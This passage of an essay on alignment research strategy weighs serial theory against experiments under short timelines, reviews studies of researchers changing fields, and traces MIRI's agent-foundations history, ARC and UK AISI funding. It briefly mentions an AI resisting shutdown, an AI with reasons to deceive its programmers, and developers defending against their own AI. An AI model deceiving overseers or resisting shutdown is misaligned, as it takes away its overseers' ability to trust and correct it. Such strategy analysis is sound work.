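Real research falls somewhere in between. If 64 agents do almost as well in one hour as one agent does in 64 hours, the problem divides well. Researchers could run the same comparison on sycophancy, an interpretability problem and a problem in agent foundations. At $4 per agent-hour, each arrangement costs $256 plus any GPUs, so they could afford to repeat it many times, which is important because results vary by chance. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' shared forum, the share of the fault that the agents repaired fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, but each figure comes from a single run.

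The next step would be to vary speed. The same model can run faster or slower depending on the hardware and on how many users share it. If one agent running twice as fast gets equally far in half the time, its thinking speed is the limit, and faster chips will raise k. If it takes nearly as long as before, the limit is something else, such as the time its experiments take or a wait for human review. Judging by the agents in Kirgis's study, the score might also stay low regardless of how many agents run, how long they have or how fast they think, in which case the agenda would have to wait for a better model.

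A theoretical problem has no automatic score, so the experiment would need graders, which Kirgis's method could supply. A theorist who has not yet published her work would give the agents her starting problem but withhold her definitions. Other theorists would then grade the agents' definitions alongside hers without knowing which were hers, which would avoid one weakness of the original study.

Her notes could also provide a direct estimate of the serial speed-up. If she spent eight months finding out that three definitions fail, and an agent rejects the same three for equally good reasons in two weeks, the agent has gone through those steps about 17 times as fast. If it rejects them for bad reasons, as the agents did with several of their own ideas in Kirgis's study, the comparison is not a valid estimate. Chen and colleagues have already published the code for their agents, so the hardest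 thing to find is a theorist who has recorded her failures and has not yet made them public.

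## What changing field costs a researcher

Most of the earlier examples used one year as the time a theorist loses by changing agenda (c in the formula for the latest useful start), but that figure was an assumption. Several studies have measured what scientists lose when they change direction. None of them covers alignment, but together they suggest that established researchers lose much more than newcomers.

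### Established scientists who move

In *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025), Hill and colleagues measured how much millions of papers and patents differed from their authors' earlier work. For papers, they compared the journals each one cited with the journals its author had cited before. About 7% of the papers closest to a researcher's earlier work were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with about 2% of those farthest away.

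People often change topic because the old one is going badly, so this comparison alone can't show that moving makes their work less influential. Hill and colleagues also looked at outside shocks, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, that drew researchers into new topics for other reasons. Larger moves still led to less influential work. The likely explanation, summarised in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026), is that a researcher's expertise, reputation and contacts are tied to the old community.

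Only the first of those three directly affects the quality of the research. A newcomer to agent foundations might do good work that few people cite because few people know her. But reputation also has some practical value in alignment, if Jurkovic is right that AI companies will only pursue agendas their leaders respect.

Other studies of citations and output are harder to interpret. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* finds that when researchers become one standard deviation more specialised, they receive about 25% more citations per paper. The gain is smaller for experienced researchers. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* finds that the most productive scientists switch topics less than average in their first 12 years and more than average afterwards. It suggests that some young scientists switch often because they find their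 area dull or too difficult, in which case low output causes the switching rather than the reverse.

### The price of redirecting a scientist

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much funding it takes to change what scientists work on. He used competitions in which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set aside $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as paediatric brain tumours. He measured how similar each topic was to each scientist's earlier publications and looked at who applied. If scientists pass up a large grant because its topic is slightly too far from their own, the size of the grant indicates how costly they think the move would be.

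Myers found that scientists needed a fourfold increase in funding to accept a project one standard deviation less similar to their earlier work. An early version of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year. A change of one standard deviation is small. To illustrate the scale, Myers uses an example in an appendix of a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Its possible next projects are a dengue vaccine in the same animals, a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, and a new method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses, all of which would keep the team in virology.

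According to Myers's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), scientists would expect roughly $4 million to change their research direction by 30%, far more than any of the NIH's common grants pays. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) concludes from Myers's data that similarity to past work influences scientists' decisions to apply for grants much more than money does.

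Myers also checked whether the grants changed what the winners studied. He compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the grant's topic, but both effects faded after four to five years. This would be a serious problem for a funder building up a field over decades, but less of a problem for one who expects automated alignment research within five years, because the effect would last about as long as it was needed.

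Myers's estimates measure how reluctant scientists are to change topic, not how much research they would lose by changing. Biomedical scientists are reluctant partly because they need pieces of equipment that often cost over $100,000 each, and partly because of habits of thought and personal preferences. A theorist needs little equipment, and someone who works on alignment out of fear of a catastrophe may change topic for less money if the new topic seems more likely to prevent it. Both suggest that alignment researchers would need less money to switch, but nobody seems to have estimated how much. Myers also found that targeted grants attract scientists who are more productive, which may more than make up for the extra expense.

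### When new labour arrives in a field

The arrival of Soviet mathematicians in the United States is a closer parallel to what AI may do to alignment research. After the Soviet Union collapsed, over 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and about a third of them settled in the United States. They were strongest in particular areas, so some American mathematicians suddenly faced many new competitors while others faced few. *Cognitive Mobility* (Borjas and Doran, 2015) uses the publications of American mathematicians from 1940 to 2009 to study how they responded.

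Many Americans left the crowded areas, and new entrants avoided those areas for the next two decades. Those who moved took longer to produce their next paper than those who stayed with familiar topics. The delay also lengthened for the Americans who faced the most competition. Borjas and Doran think this may be because many people from one narrow area were trying to enter another at the same time. If so, the more researchers take the advice to move to serial work, the longer the move will delay each of them.

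Experienced and highly productive mathematicians were less likely to switch. When the most able did switch, their extra delay was shorter, so slow learning doesn't seem to explain their reluctance. They may have gained more from working alongside the newcomers. An excellent interpretability researcher could likewise gain more by staying in her field if she is good at directing AI workers.

Competition from AI differs from competition from the émigrés, who mostly kept to their own subjects. Before 1992, 47% of their papers were in typically Soviet areas, and after they moved, in the 1990s, 41% still were. An American who left those areas therefore escaped much of the competition. But an alignment researcher who spends 18 months learning theory may find that AI can do theory too by then.

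### People at the start of a career

Newcomers seem to lose less from changing field. Xiang and colleagues studied 171,347 PhD applications to a large American university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to enter a different field from their last degree. After allowing for grades and other differences, an average change of field lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points from a baseline of 15%, the same effect as a 0.06-point drop in undergraduate grade average.

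Among students who enrolled, those who had made an average-sized change of field were 10.7% less likely to graduate at any given time than those who hadn't changed. They published about as much and were cited about as often. They were no more likely to produce exceptional work, so the study doesn't support the idea that people who change field trade risk for a chance of great success. It covers only admitted students, though, and those who struggle most with a new subject may never be admitted.

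A referee from the new field may help. The admissions penalty was about three quarters smaller with one, although this result was statistically significant on only two of the three measures of distance between fields.

### Why alignment may be different

Alignment is a young field, so a newcomer has less established knowledge to catch up on than a chemist who moves into economics. Its topics may also be closer together. Someone who studies deception in language models already knows why people worry about goals that AI systems hide, and has probably read some of the theory. But the work can be very different. An experimentalist may not have proved a theorem in years, and agent foundations may be as far from her daily work as pure mathematics is from software engineering. Researchers could apply the similarity measures from these studies to alignment papers, but nobody seems to have published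 an attempt.

AI tools may also make retraining faster, since a tutor that can explain a proof in many ways would help anyone learning a new subject. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) suggests that AI could let individuals test riskier ideas by reducing the losses from failure.

So far there is little sign that language models are changing what scientists choose to study. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) compares grant proposals from 2023 to 2025 with the same investigators' proposals from the previous two years. Proposals that relied more on language models were no farther from the investigators' earlier work than other proposals. The study estimates how much AI contributed to each proposal but doesn't show whether anyone used it to learn a new field. The models were also much weaker then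 than they are today.

### What an alignment researcher gives up

An established experimentalist who moves to serial theory can expect several kinds of cost:

- *Learning.* She has to learn new vocabulary and mathematics, and also what the new community accepts as progress. In agent foundations that last part may take longest, since experiments seldom settle whether a definition is right.
- *Lost output.* Her old projects stop before the new ones produce anything. The loss is largest for people whose current work is urgent and has no obvious successor.
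- *Engineering skill.* Tools for training and studying models change within months, so her knowledge of them goes out of date. This cost is probably falling, because AI now does most of the coding at the leading companies and the skill would lose value even if she stayed.
- *Access.* A post at an AI company may come with unreleased models and large amounts of computing power. If she gives it up, she may also lose the AI researchers who were supposed to finish her theory.
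- *Mentors and jobs.* Agent foundations is a small field, and few people can supervise a beginner. Kidd has said that alignment researchers often need an apprenticeship.
- *Reputation.* A physicist who had changed direction successfully told Physics Today (2024) that he didn't know how much tolerance his colleagues and institution would have shown if the changes had failed.
- *The way back.* If the theory goes nowhere, her old post may be gone, and so may the job itself if AI has taken it over.

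The last cost is easy to overlook because most studies of changing field take it for granted that the old field will still exist.

There seem to be no published figures for alignment on how long an experimentalist takes to become productive in theory, how many give up, or how many people compete for each theory post, so the 18 months in the next example is an assumption.

### Eighteen months of retraining

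Suppose a researcher needs 18 months to become productive in theory and produces nothing useful before then. Once automated alignment research arrives, AI can replace her. The time left for productive work depends heavily on the arrival date:

| Automated research arrives in | Productive time after the move | Share of the remaining time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6 months | 25% |
| 5 years | 3.5 years | 70% |
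| 10 years | 8.5 years | 85% |

If the date is 2027, as Lifland and colleagues now expect, she won't finish retraining in time.

The assumption that she produces nothing for 18 months is pessimistic. If her output instead rises evenly from zero to its full level over that period, she loses only nine months of work, and the shares become about 63%, 85% and 93%. AI tutoring would produce the same shares if it cut a completely unproductive period from 18 months to nine. Faster retraining therefore helps most if automated research is close. In the two-year case, it raises her productive time from six months to 15.

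A researcher who considers all three dates equally likely can expect 4.2 productive years as a theorist. The ten-year case accounts for 68% of that expected time, compared with 59% if she stays in her current field. Moving therefore makes her more dependent on long timelines, even though she may be doing it because she is worried about short ones.

The 18 months of retraining are a reason not to move, but they matter less in deciding whether to move now or later. Suppose automated alignment research is five years away, and AI will take over her present work in two years. If she moves now, she gets 3.5 years of theory. If she moves in two years, she gets two years of her present work and 1.5 years of theory. Retraining takes 18 months either way, so she is choosing between two more years of theory and two more years of her present work. Once fewer than 18 months remain, she can no longer finish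 retraining in time.

### Newcomers and people already nearby

A newcomer has to train whichever field she chooses. If theory takes her 18 months to learn and experimental work takes 12, choosing theory delays her by only six months. A mathematician who already studies the theory of machine learning may also need only six months to start working on agent foundations.

The table below shows how many times more valuable a year of theory must be than a year of the alternative for each person to break even. The alternative is to do experimental work, for the newcomer, or to continue present work, for everyone else, until automated alignment research arrives. The training times are invented.

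| Person | Arrives in 2 years | Arrives in 5 years | Arrives in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established experimentalist (18 months to learn theory) | 4.00 | 1.43 | 1.18 |
| Newcomer (18 months for theory, 12 for experiments) | 2.00 | 1.14 | 1.06 |
| Mathematician already near the subject (6 months) | 1.33 | 1.11 | 1.05 |

With two years left, an experimentalist should move to theory only if she thinks it is at least four times as valuable as her current work, while a mathematician needs to think it is only a third more valuable. They can agree completely about timelines and the importance of theory and still be right to choose differently.

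With ten years left, the three are close together. The time spent training then matters far less than how good each person would be at theory, which is hard to predict from her skill at experiments.

The table includes only time, so it makes the newcomer's position look slightly worse than it is. She has no senior post to lose and no engineering skills that would decay. But she depends more on finding a mentor, because she doesn't have a research record that would let her work alone.

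### Moving part of the way

An experimentalist could learn theory half-time and keep her job. If she learns as efficiently part-time, this takes three years instead of 18 months. If automated research is five years away, she does a year and a half's worth of her present work while she learns, then two years of full-time theory. She gets 3.5 productive years, the same as with a full switch, but 1.5 of them go to experiments instead of theory. She also keeps her salary, her access to models and the chance to change her mind.

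If automated research is two years away, she won't finish learning the subject in time, but she will still do a year's worth of experiments. That may well be worth more than the six months of theory she would get from a full switch. One day a week is too little in either case, because at that rate she would need seven and a half years to learn the subject.

Half-time work is better suited to studying theory than to doing theoretical research. If she stays half-time after her training, the last two years give the agenda only one year of serial progress. A second half-time researcher could make up the difference on a parallel project, but on a serial one the second would have to pick up exactly where the first left off each time, and much of what the first knows may be difficult to write down.

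She could also work with a theorist by testing proposed definitions on real models, without becoming a theorist herself. She would keep her skills while learning what theorists need. If she moved later, she would already have a colleague in the field who could vouch for her, much like the referees in the study by Xiang and colleagues.

### Moving when the signs appear

In a staged move, a researcher decides in advance what would make her continue. The first stage could be a three-month trial on an open problem, supervised by someone in the field. If AI automates research in five years, the trial would take up 5% of the time left. She would learn whether she is any good at theory, which she couldn't learn from a forecast.

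After that, she should watch whether AI can do her current job, including recovering from a failed approach. She could test this as Kirgis and colleagues did, with a question from her own unpublished work. She should also watch whether theorists are still needed to see why a definition failed and choose the next one. If AI can do her job but not theirs, she has a good reason to move. If it can do both, she gains nothing by moving. If it can do neither, she can wait, as long as she has enough time left to retrain.

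That last condition is hard to meet. If she needs 18 months of training, a sign that appears a year before automated research is no use to her. Lifland's sudden change of forecast suggests that warnings can come late.

Training in advance reduces how much warning a researcher needs. If she studies half-time for two years, she completes 12 of the 18 months of training, and a sign that appears nine months before automation leaves her three months of productive theory. She gives up a year's worth of her present work whether or not the sign appears. Because that is a lot to give up for three months, training in advance makes sense mainly for people who expect the warning to come years ahead or who would need little training.

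### Directing new people instead

Funders can change the balance of the field by supporting new entrants, without persuading anyone to leave a job. The mathematicians' response to the Soviet influx came partly from new entrants, who chose different areas from the start. Newcomers seem to lose little by choosing one subject over another, so a grant that attracts a new PhD student to theory may be far cheaper than one that persuades an experienced experimentalist to retrain.

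Myers knew of no grant just for scientists to change their laboratory's focus, because funders nearly always expect research in return. An alignment funder could pay experienced researchers who would be good theorists to spend 18 months learning, with no papers due, and ask their employers to hold their posts. This would cover their lost income and make it easier to go back, though it couldn't replace the work they would have done in that time.

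Both approaches require mentors, and on a serial agenda mentoring takes time from the work that determines when the agenda finishes. A theorist with three years left before research is automated loses about seven months of serial progress if she gives one day a week to trainees. The trainees can take over if she leaves, or start a different agenda once they have learned enough, but they would have only 18 months for either. A funder who expects automated research that soon may do better not to ask the best theorists to mentor, and to pay for trainees only where mentoring wouldn't delay a serial agenda.

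## Groups that bet on long theoretical work

Of the groups that have spent years on serial alignment theory, MIRI has left the fullest public record of why it made this bet and why it gave up. Its founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. Around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment instead, because Yudkowsky had concluded that greater intelligence wouldn't bring greater morality. In 2013 it made agent foundations its main focus.

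### The 2014 agenda

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, explained why anyone should start work on alignment when smarter-than-human AI was probably decades away. They thought most of the practical work would have to wait for working designs, so they chose problems that almost any advanced AI would raise. One was that standard theories of learning treat the learner as separate from its environment, but a real AI is part of the world it is trying to predict. Another was how to give an AI preferences that let people shut it down with a button, without giving it a reason to press the button itself or to stop anyone else from pressing it.

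Soares and Fallenstein compared this work to the early theory of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer could search the whole tree, but programmers now knew what their programs should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of general intelligence.

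They had also considered leaving the work to AI. They expected AI to do much of computer science eventually, so they limited the agenda to problems that people could not safely delegate. If an AI has reasons to deceive its programmers, the programmers can't trust it to design an AI without such reasons. This is an argument for people to do the theoretical work even if AI could do successive steps very quickly, because they couldn't rely on its results. People would then have to do all of the serial work on these problems themselves before transformative AI arrived.

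Soares and Fallenstein accepted that starting early might make their work irrelevant, but they thought not preparing at all was a much larger risk.

### Shorter timelines and a more parallel programme

By 2017 MIRI's staff expected AGI sooner than they had before, partly because AlphaGo had beaten the best human Go players without a major conceptual breakthrough. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) still gave a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not exist by 2035. But it noted that shorter timelines change which research can produce useful results in time, and make it more likely that AGI will resemble existing machine learning.

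In the same update, Soares scored the largest result in each part of the agenda on a scale from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress).

| Research area | 2015: predicted, achieved | 2016: predicted, achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about uncertain mathematics, and learning as part of the world | 3, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Decision theory | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Reasoning about agents smarter than oneself | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
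| Building agents that tolerate human error | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Specifying what an AI should value | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |

Progress matched or beat the predictions in the three most abstract areas. It mostly fell short in the last two, which are closest to what people would need to align a real system. Perhaps the last two areas depended on theory that did not exist yet, or perhaps the abstract problems were easier. The scores are one person's ratings of his own organisation's work.

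MIRI then put most of its effort into a new programme that relied more on engineering. Soares (2018) wrote in *2018 Update* that the purpose was still "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. The researchers now wrote software to test their ideas. They also looked for an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that developers use to train neural networks, because they wanted AI that would be easier to understand and align.

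Soares wrote that "haste is essential" and that the new research scaled better with researcher hours. Good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to it, whereas only an unusual kind of mathematician had been able to speed up the old agenda. MIRI therefore responded to shorter timelines by moving towards parallel work, the opposite of the advice researchers now hear. This made sense because few people then expected AI to take over the engineering within a few years.

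In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the research to end soon, but in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) he wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. They lost hope partly because they were moving too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive.

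This verdict applied to the 2017 programme, not to agent foundations, which a smaller team continued. The failure of a more parallel programme doesn't show that the serial one would have succeeded.

### The turn to policy

In January 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that it would probably prioritize policy and communication over research. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and it wanted governments to agree to halt work on smarter-than-human AI. A few months earlier, it had polled most of its researchers on when AGI would arrive. Their median estimate was nine years, and the mean was 14.6.

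The agent foundations team left that June. According to MIRI, Soares and Yudkowsky increasingly doubted that such work would yield significant results "within the relevant timeframes". By December, MIRI (2024) had concluded that alignment research, both its own and other people's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

Nine years isn't obviously too short for a team that is already working on its agenda. Suppose the agenda needs 12 serial years, as in the earlier examples, and transformative AI arrives in nine. If automated researchers work at five times the human pace for the last nine months, people supply 8.25 serial years and AI supplies the other 3.75. If the agenda needs 25 serial years, AI has to do the work at that pace for the last four years. MIRI's pessimism therefore makes most sense if the agenda is very long or if nobody can trust AI to help with it.

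Soares and Yudkowsky also have a reason that has little to do with dates. They think people should find ways to enhance human cognition before trying to align AI, because researchers at humanity's current level of intelligence might fail even with several more decades.

Not everyone agreed with the change. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, argued that MIRI still had the greater advantage in research in the medium to long term. A reader of the announcement thought that people might solve alignment within ten years, because only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches and many of them shared the same assumptions. The reader compared them to the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein did without it, and gave Newton, Einstein and Darwin as examples of sudden conceptual progress. But Darwin's work was slow, though it looks sudden from outside. He began his notebooks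 on evolution in 1837 and published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859.

The change also took time away from research. Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that the decision process, and then grant and job applications, had used up much of his research time in the first half of the year.

If MIRI's new strategy succeeds, theorists could have much more time. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes the goal as stopping frontier development for "a very long time". One reader asked why MIRI wouldn't keep sponsoring the research that a halt would make possible. Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, answered that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations, although he thought it was good that the work existed. He said MIRI was open to other projects that would pay off only with a pause. Another reader wanted such theory to be ready in case AI could soon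 help with it, which is close to Nesov's argument for preparing agendas that AI can continue.

### Premature, too late or wrong

MIRI's own statements fit three explanations, and each of them implies something that researchers could look for.

In 2014 nobody could study a large language model, and Ord's point about nearsightedness applies to anyone who chooses problems before knowing what advanced AI will look like. If the agenda was premature for these reasons, theorists who return to the same problems now, with current models to experiment on, should progress much faster than the original team did. For example, someone might find a good definition of a goal by examining how a network represents one.

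If MIRI's agenda came too late, its problems were the right ones but needed more years than remained. In that case, later researchers should be able to build on MIRI's results, and the completed theory should help people align real systems. AI may soon let people test part of this, because it is already good at proving precisely stated conjectures. It could finish the parts of the agenda that are already precise, and people could then see whether the answers were useful.

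If MIRI's agenda was the wrong one, a completed theory would help very little. MIRI did complete some pieces, including logical induction, a method its researchers published in 2016 for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. Ten years later it doesn't seem to have changed how AI companies train or test their models. Soares wanted results of this kind to make future developers less confused, though he admitted that the evidence for this was mostly abstract argument. He never expected them to lead directly to aligned systems. His bet is hard to refute because nobody has said how much less confused developers should be by now.

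"Premature" best describes how MIRI chose its problems, since by 2017 its staff already thought AGI was more likely to resemble ordinary machine learning. But it is a weak reason for giving up in 2024, when theorists finally had capable models to study. "Too late" is still a forecast, because transformative AI has not arrived. Soares's own uncertainty about the cause is probably the most accurate verdict on the 2017 programme.

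The history is also a poor test of long serial research. Agent foundations was MIRI's main focus for about four years, and its replacement lasted about as long, while the serial chunks in Soares's toy model take 25 years. Even in the smaller agent foundations effort, almost all the researchers changed around 2014 and again around 2017, so later researchers had to pick up ideas that others had started.

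MIRI is an unusual organisation, and it judged its own work. It kept most of its research after 2017 private, so outsiders can't check whether the programme failed for the reasons its leaders gave. Its leaders had also lost hope in most other alignment research, so their move away from theory isn't evidence that they would have done better running experiments. Opinions inside MIRI still differ. In a discussion of its fundraiser (MIRI, 2025), one employee, speaking personally, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas have become basic to discussions of agency.

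### Manheim's reply to Yudkowsky

David Manheim, who founded the Israeli research organisation ALTER, responded to Yudkowsky's pessimism in 2023. He thought it "at best premature" to conclude that timelines are too short for agent foundations to have much effect.

He argued that theory helps practical alignment, since many experiments on machine-learning systems investigate problems that theorists identified years earlier. For example, the 2014 agenda described why an AI might resist shutdown, and experimenters now test whether language models do. But the experimenters needed only a description of the problem, which MIRI had at the start. MIRI never found a solution. This supports some theoretical work to identify problems, but it's a weaker argument for spending 12 years trying to solve one.

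Manheim also pointed out that timelines are uncertain, that policy might lengthen them and that short timelines make every approach less likely to succeed. The last point doesn't do much to support long theoretical work, because if transformative AI is three years away, the chance of success falls much less for a project that needs two years than for one that needs 12.

He also worried that after AGI, oversight and regulation might keep roughly human-level systems under control for a decade or two but fail once AI becomes far more capable. Theory could then be essential. In the simple model, though, AI working at five times the human pace would do 50 serial years of work in a ten-year window. An earlier start by people would therefore hardly matter unless they couldn't trust AI with the theory, which was the worry in 2014. When a reader asked whether language models might speed up theoretical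 safety research, Manheim replied that he expected them to help capabilities just as much. He thought AI able to do such work would be a net loss, and wanted a pause on more capable models.

His argument about resources is more convincing. He thought that language-model safety was no longer severely short of money, and that the people best suited to mathematical research were less suited to deep learning. One reader added that mathematics costs little because it needs little computing power. If so, a mathematician who works on theory takes little away from urgent experiments, but this is no reason for an experimentalist to retrain.

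Manheim agreed that agent foundations was unlikely to make AI safe within a few years, and that it would be foolish to neglect work that is critical for the coming decade. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagree less than it seems. Yudkowsky doubts that theory can solve the problem in time, while Manheim thinks it can be worth some people's effort even if it doesn't.

### Groups that continued or funded theory

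Vanessa Kosoy's programme applies learning theory, the mathematics of what a system can learn from data, to the problems of agency. With Alex Appel she developed infra-Bayesianism, a way to reason when none of the hypotheses a learner considers is true. MIRI listed infra-Bayesianism among its most interesting public work of 2020, the year MIRI gave up on its main programme. ALTER (2024) reported in mid-2024 that the research was continuing with contributions from MATS scholars, and that the research would become more fully separate from ALTER. The agenda has therefore outlasted MIRI's commitment to theory, but that doesn't show it will finish in time.

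ARC's agenda depends less on a long series of future steps, because it already has a precise target for understanding neural networks, and many people or AI copies can work towards that target at once. It therefore suits short timelines better than an agenda that is still looking for its basic definitions. Soares made a similar claim about MIRI's new programme in 2018, but ARC's claim is easier to check because its target has a numerical test.

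The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tries to divide theoretical work into parts from the start. Its alignment team sketches a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, leaves gaps where evidence or proofs are missing, and looks for people to fill them. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) gives the example of debate, whose parts can be tested with both proofs and experiments. UK AISI expects that people with different expertise can work on many of these parts in parallel.

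This could save a lot of serial time if the sketch is right, but if it is wrong, people may fill dozens of gaps in an argument that doesn't work.

AISI's Alignment Project pays for such work on a much larger scale. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000 each. The project's backers include governments, charities and AI companies. When the project launched, UK AISI said it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the safety community underrated, and it listed them roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. Its reasons, neglect and the need for more disciplines, hold for a wide range of timelines. A fund can also support theory and experiments at the same time, while a single researcher usually has to choose.

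In an October 2025 talk, Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, gave another reason to fund both. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* summarises the two possibilities he described. In "Adversaria", alignment is a security problem in which developers have to defend against their own AI. In "Basinland", they mainly have to steer training towards a region where good behaviour is stable. Irving didn't think anyone knew which is true. Guarantees from theory would probably matter more in Adversaria, and experiments might be enough in Basinland, so not knowing which is true partly means not knowing whether alignment needs long serial work at all. According to 80,000 Hours, Irving has since co-founded Resolution, a research organisation working on aligning superintelligence.

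Funding for theory can change faster than the research does. In March 2026, UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* still told researchers to expect a new round of applications that summer. By August, UK AISI thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it planned other academic grants. A theorist with a 12-year agenda may have to find new funding several times, which takes time away from research.
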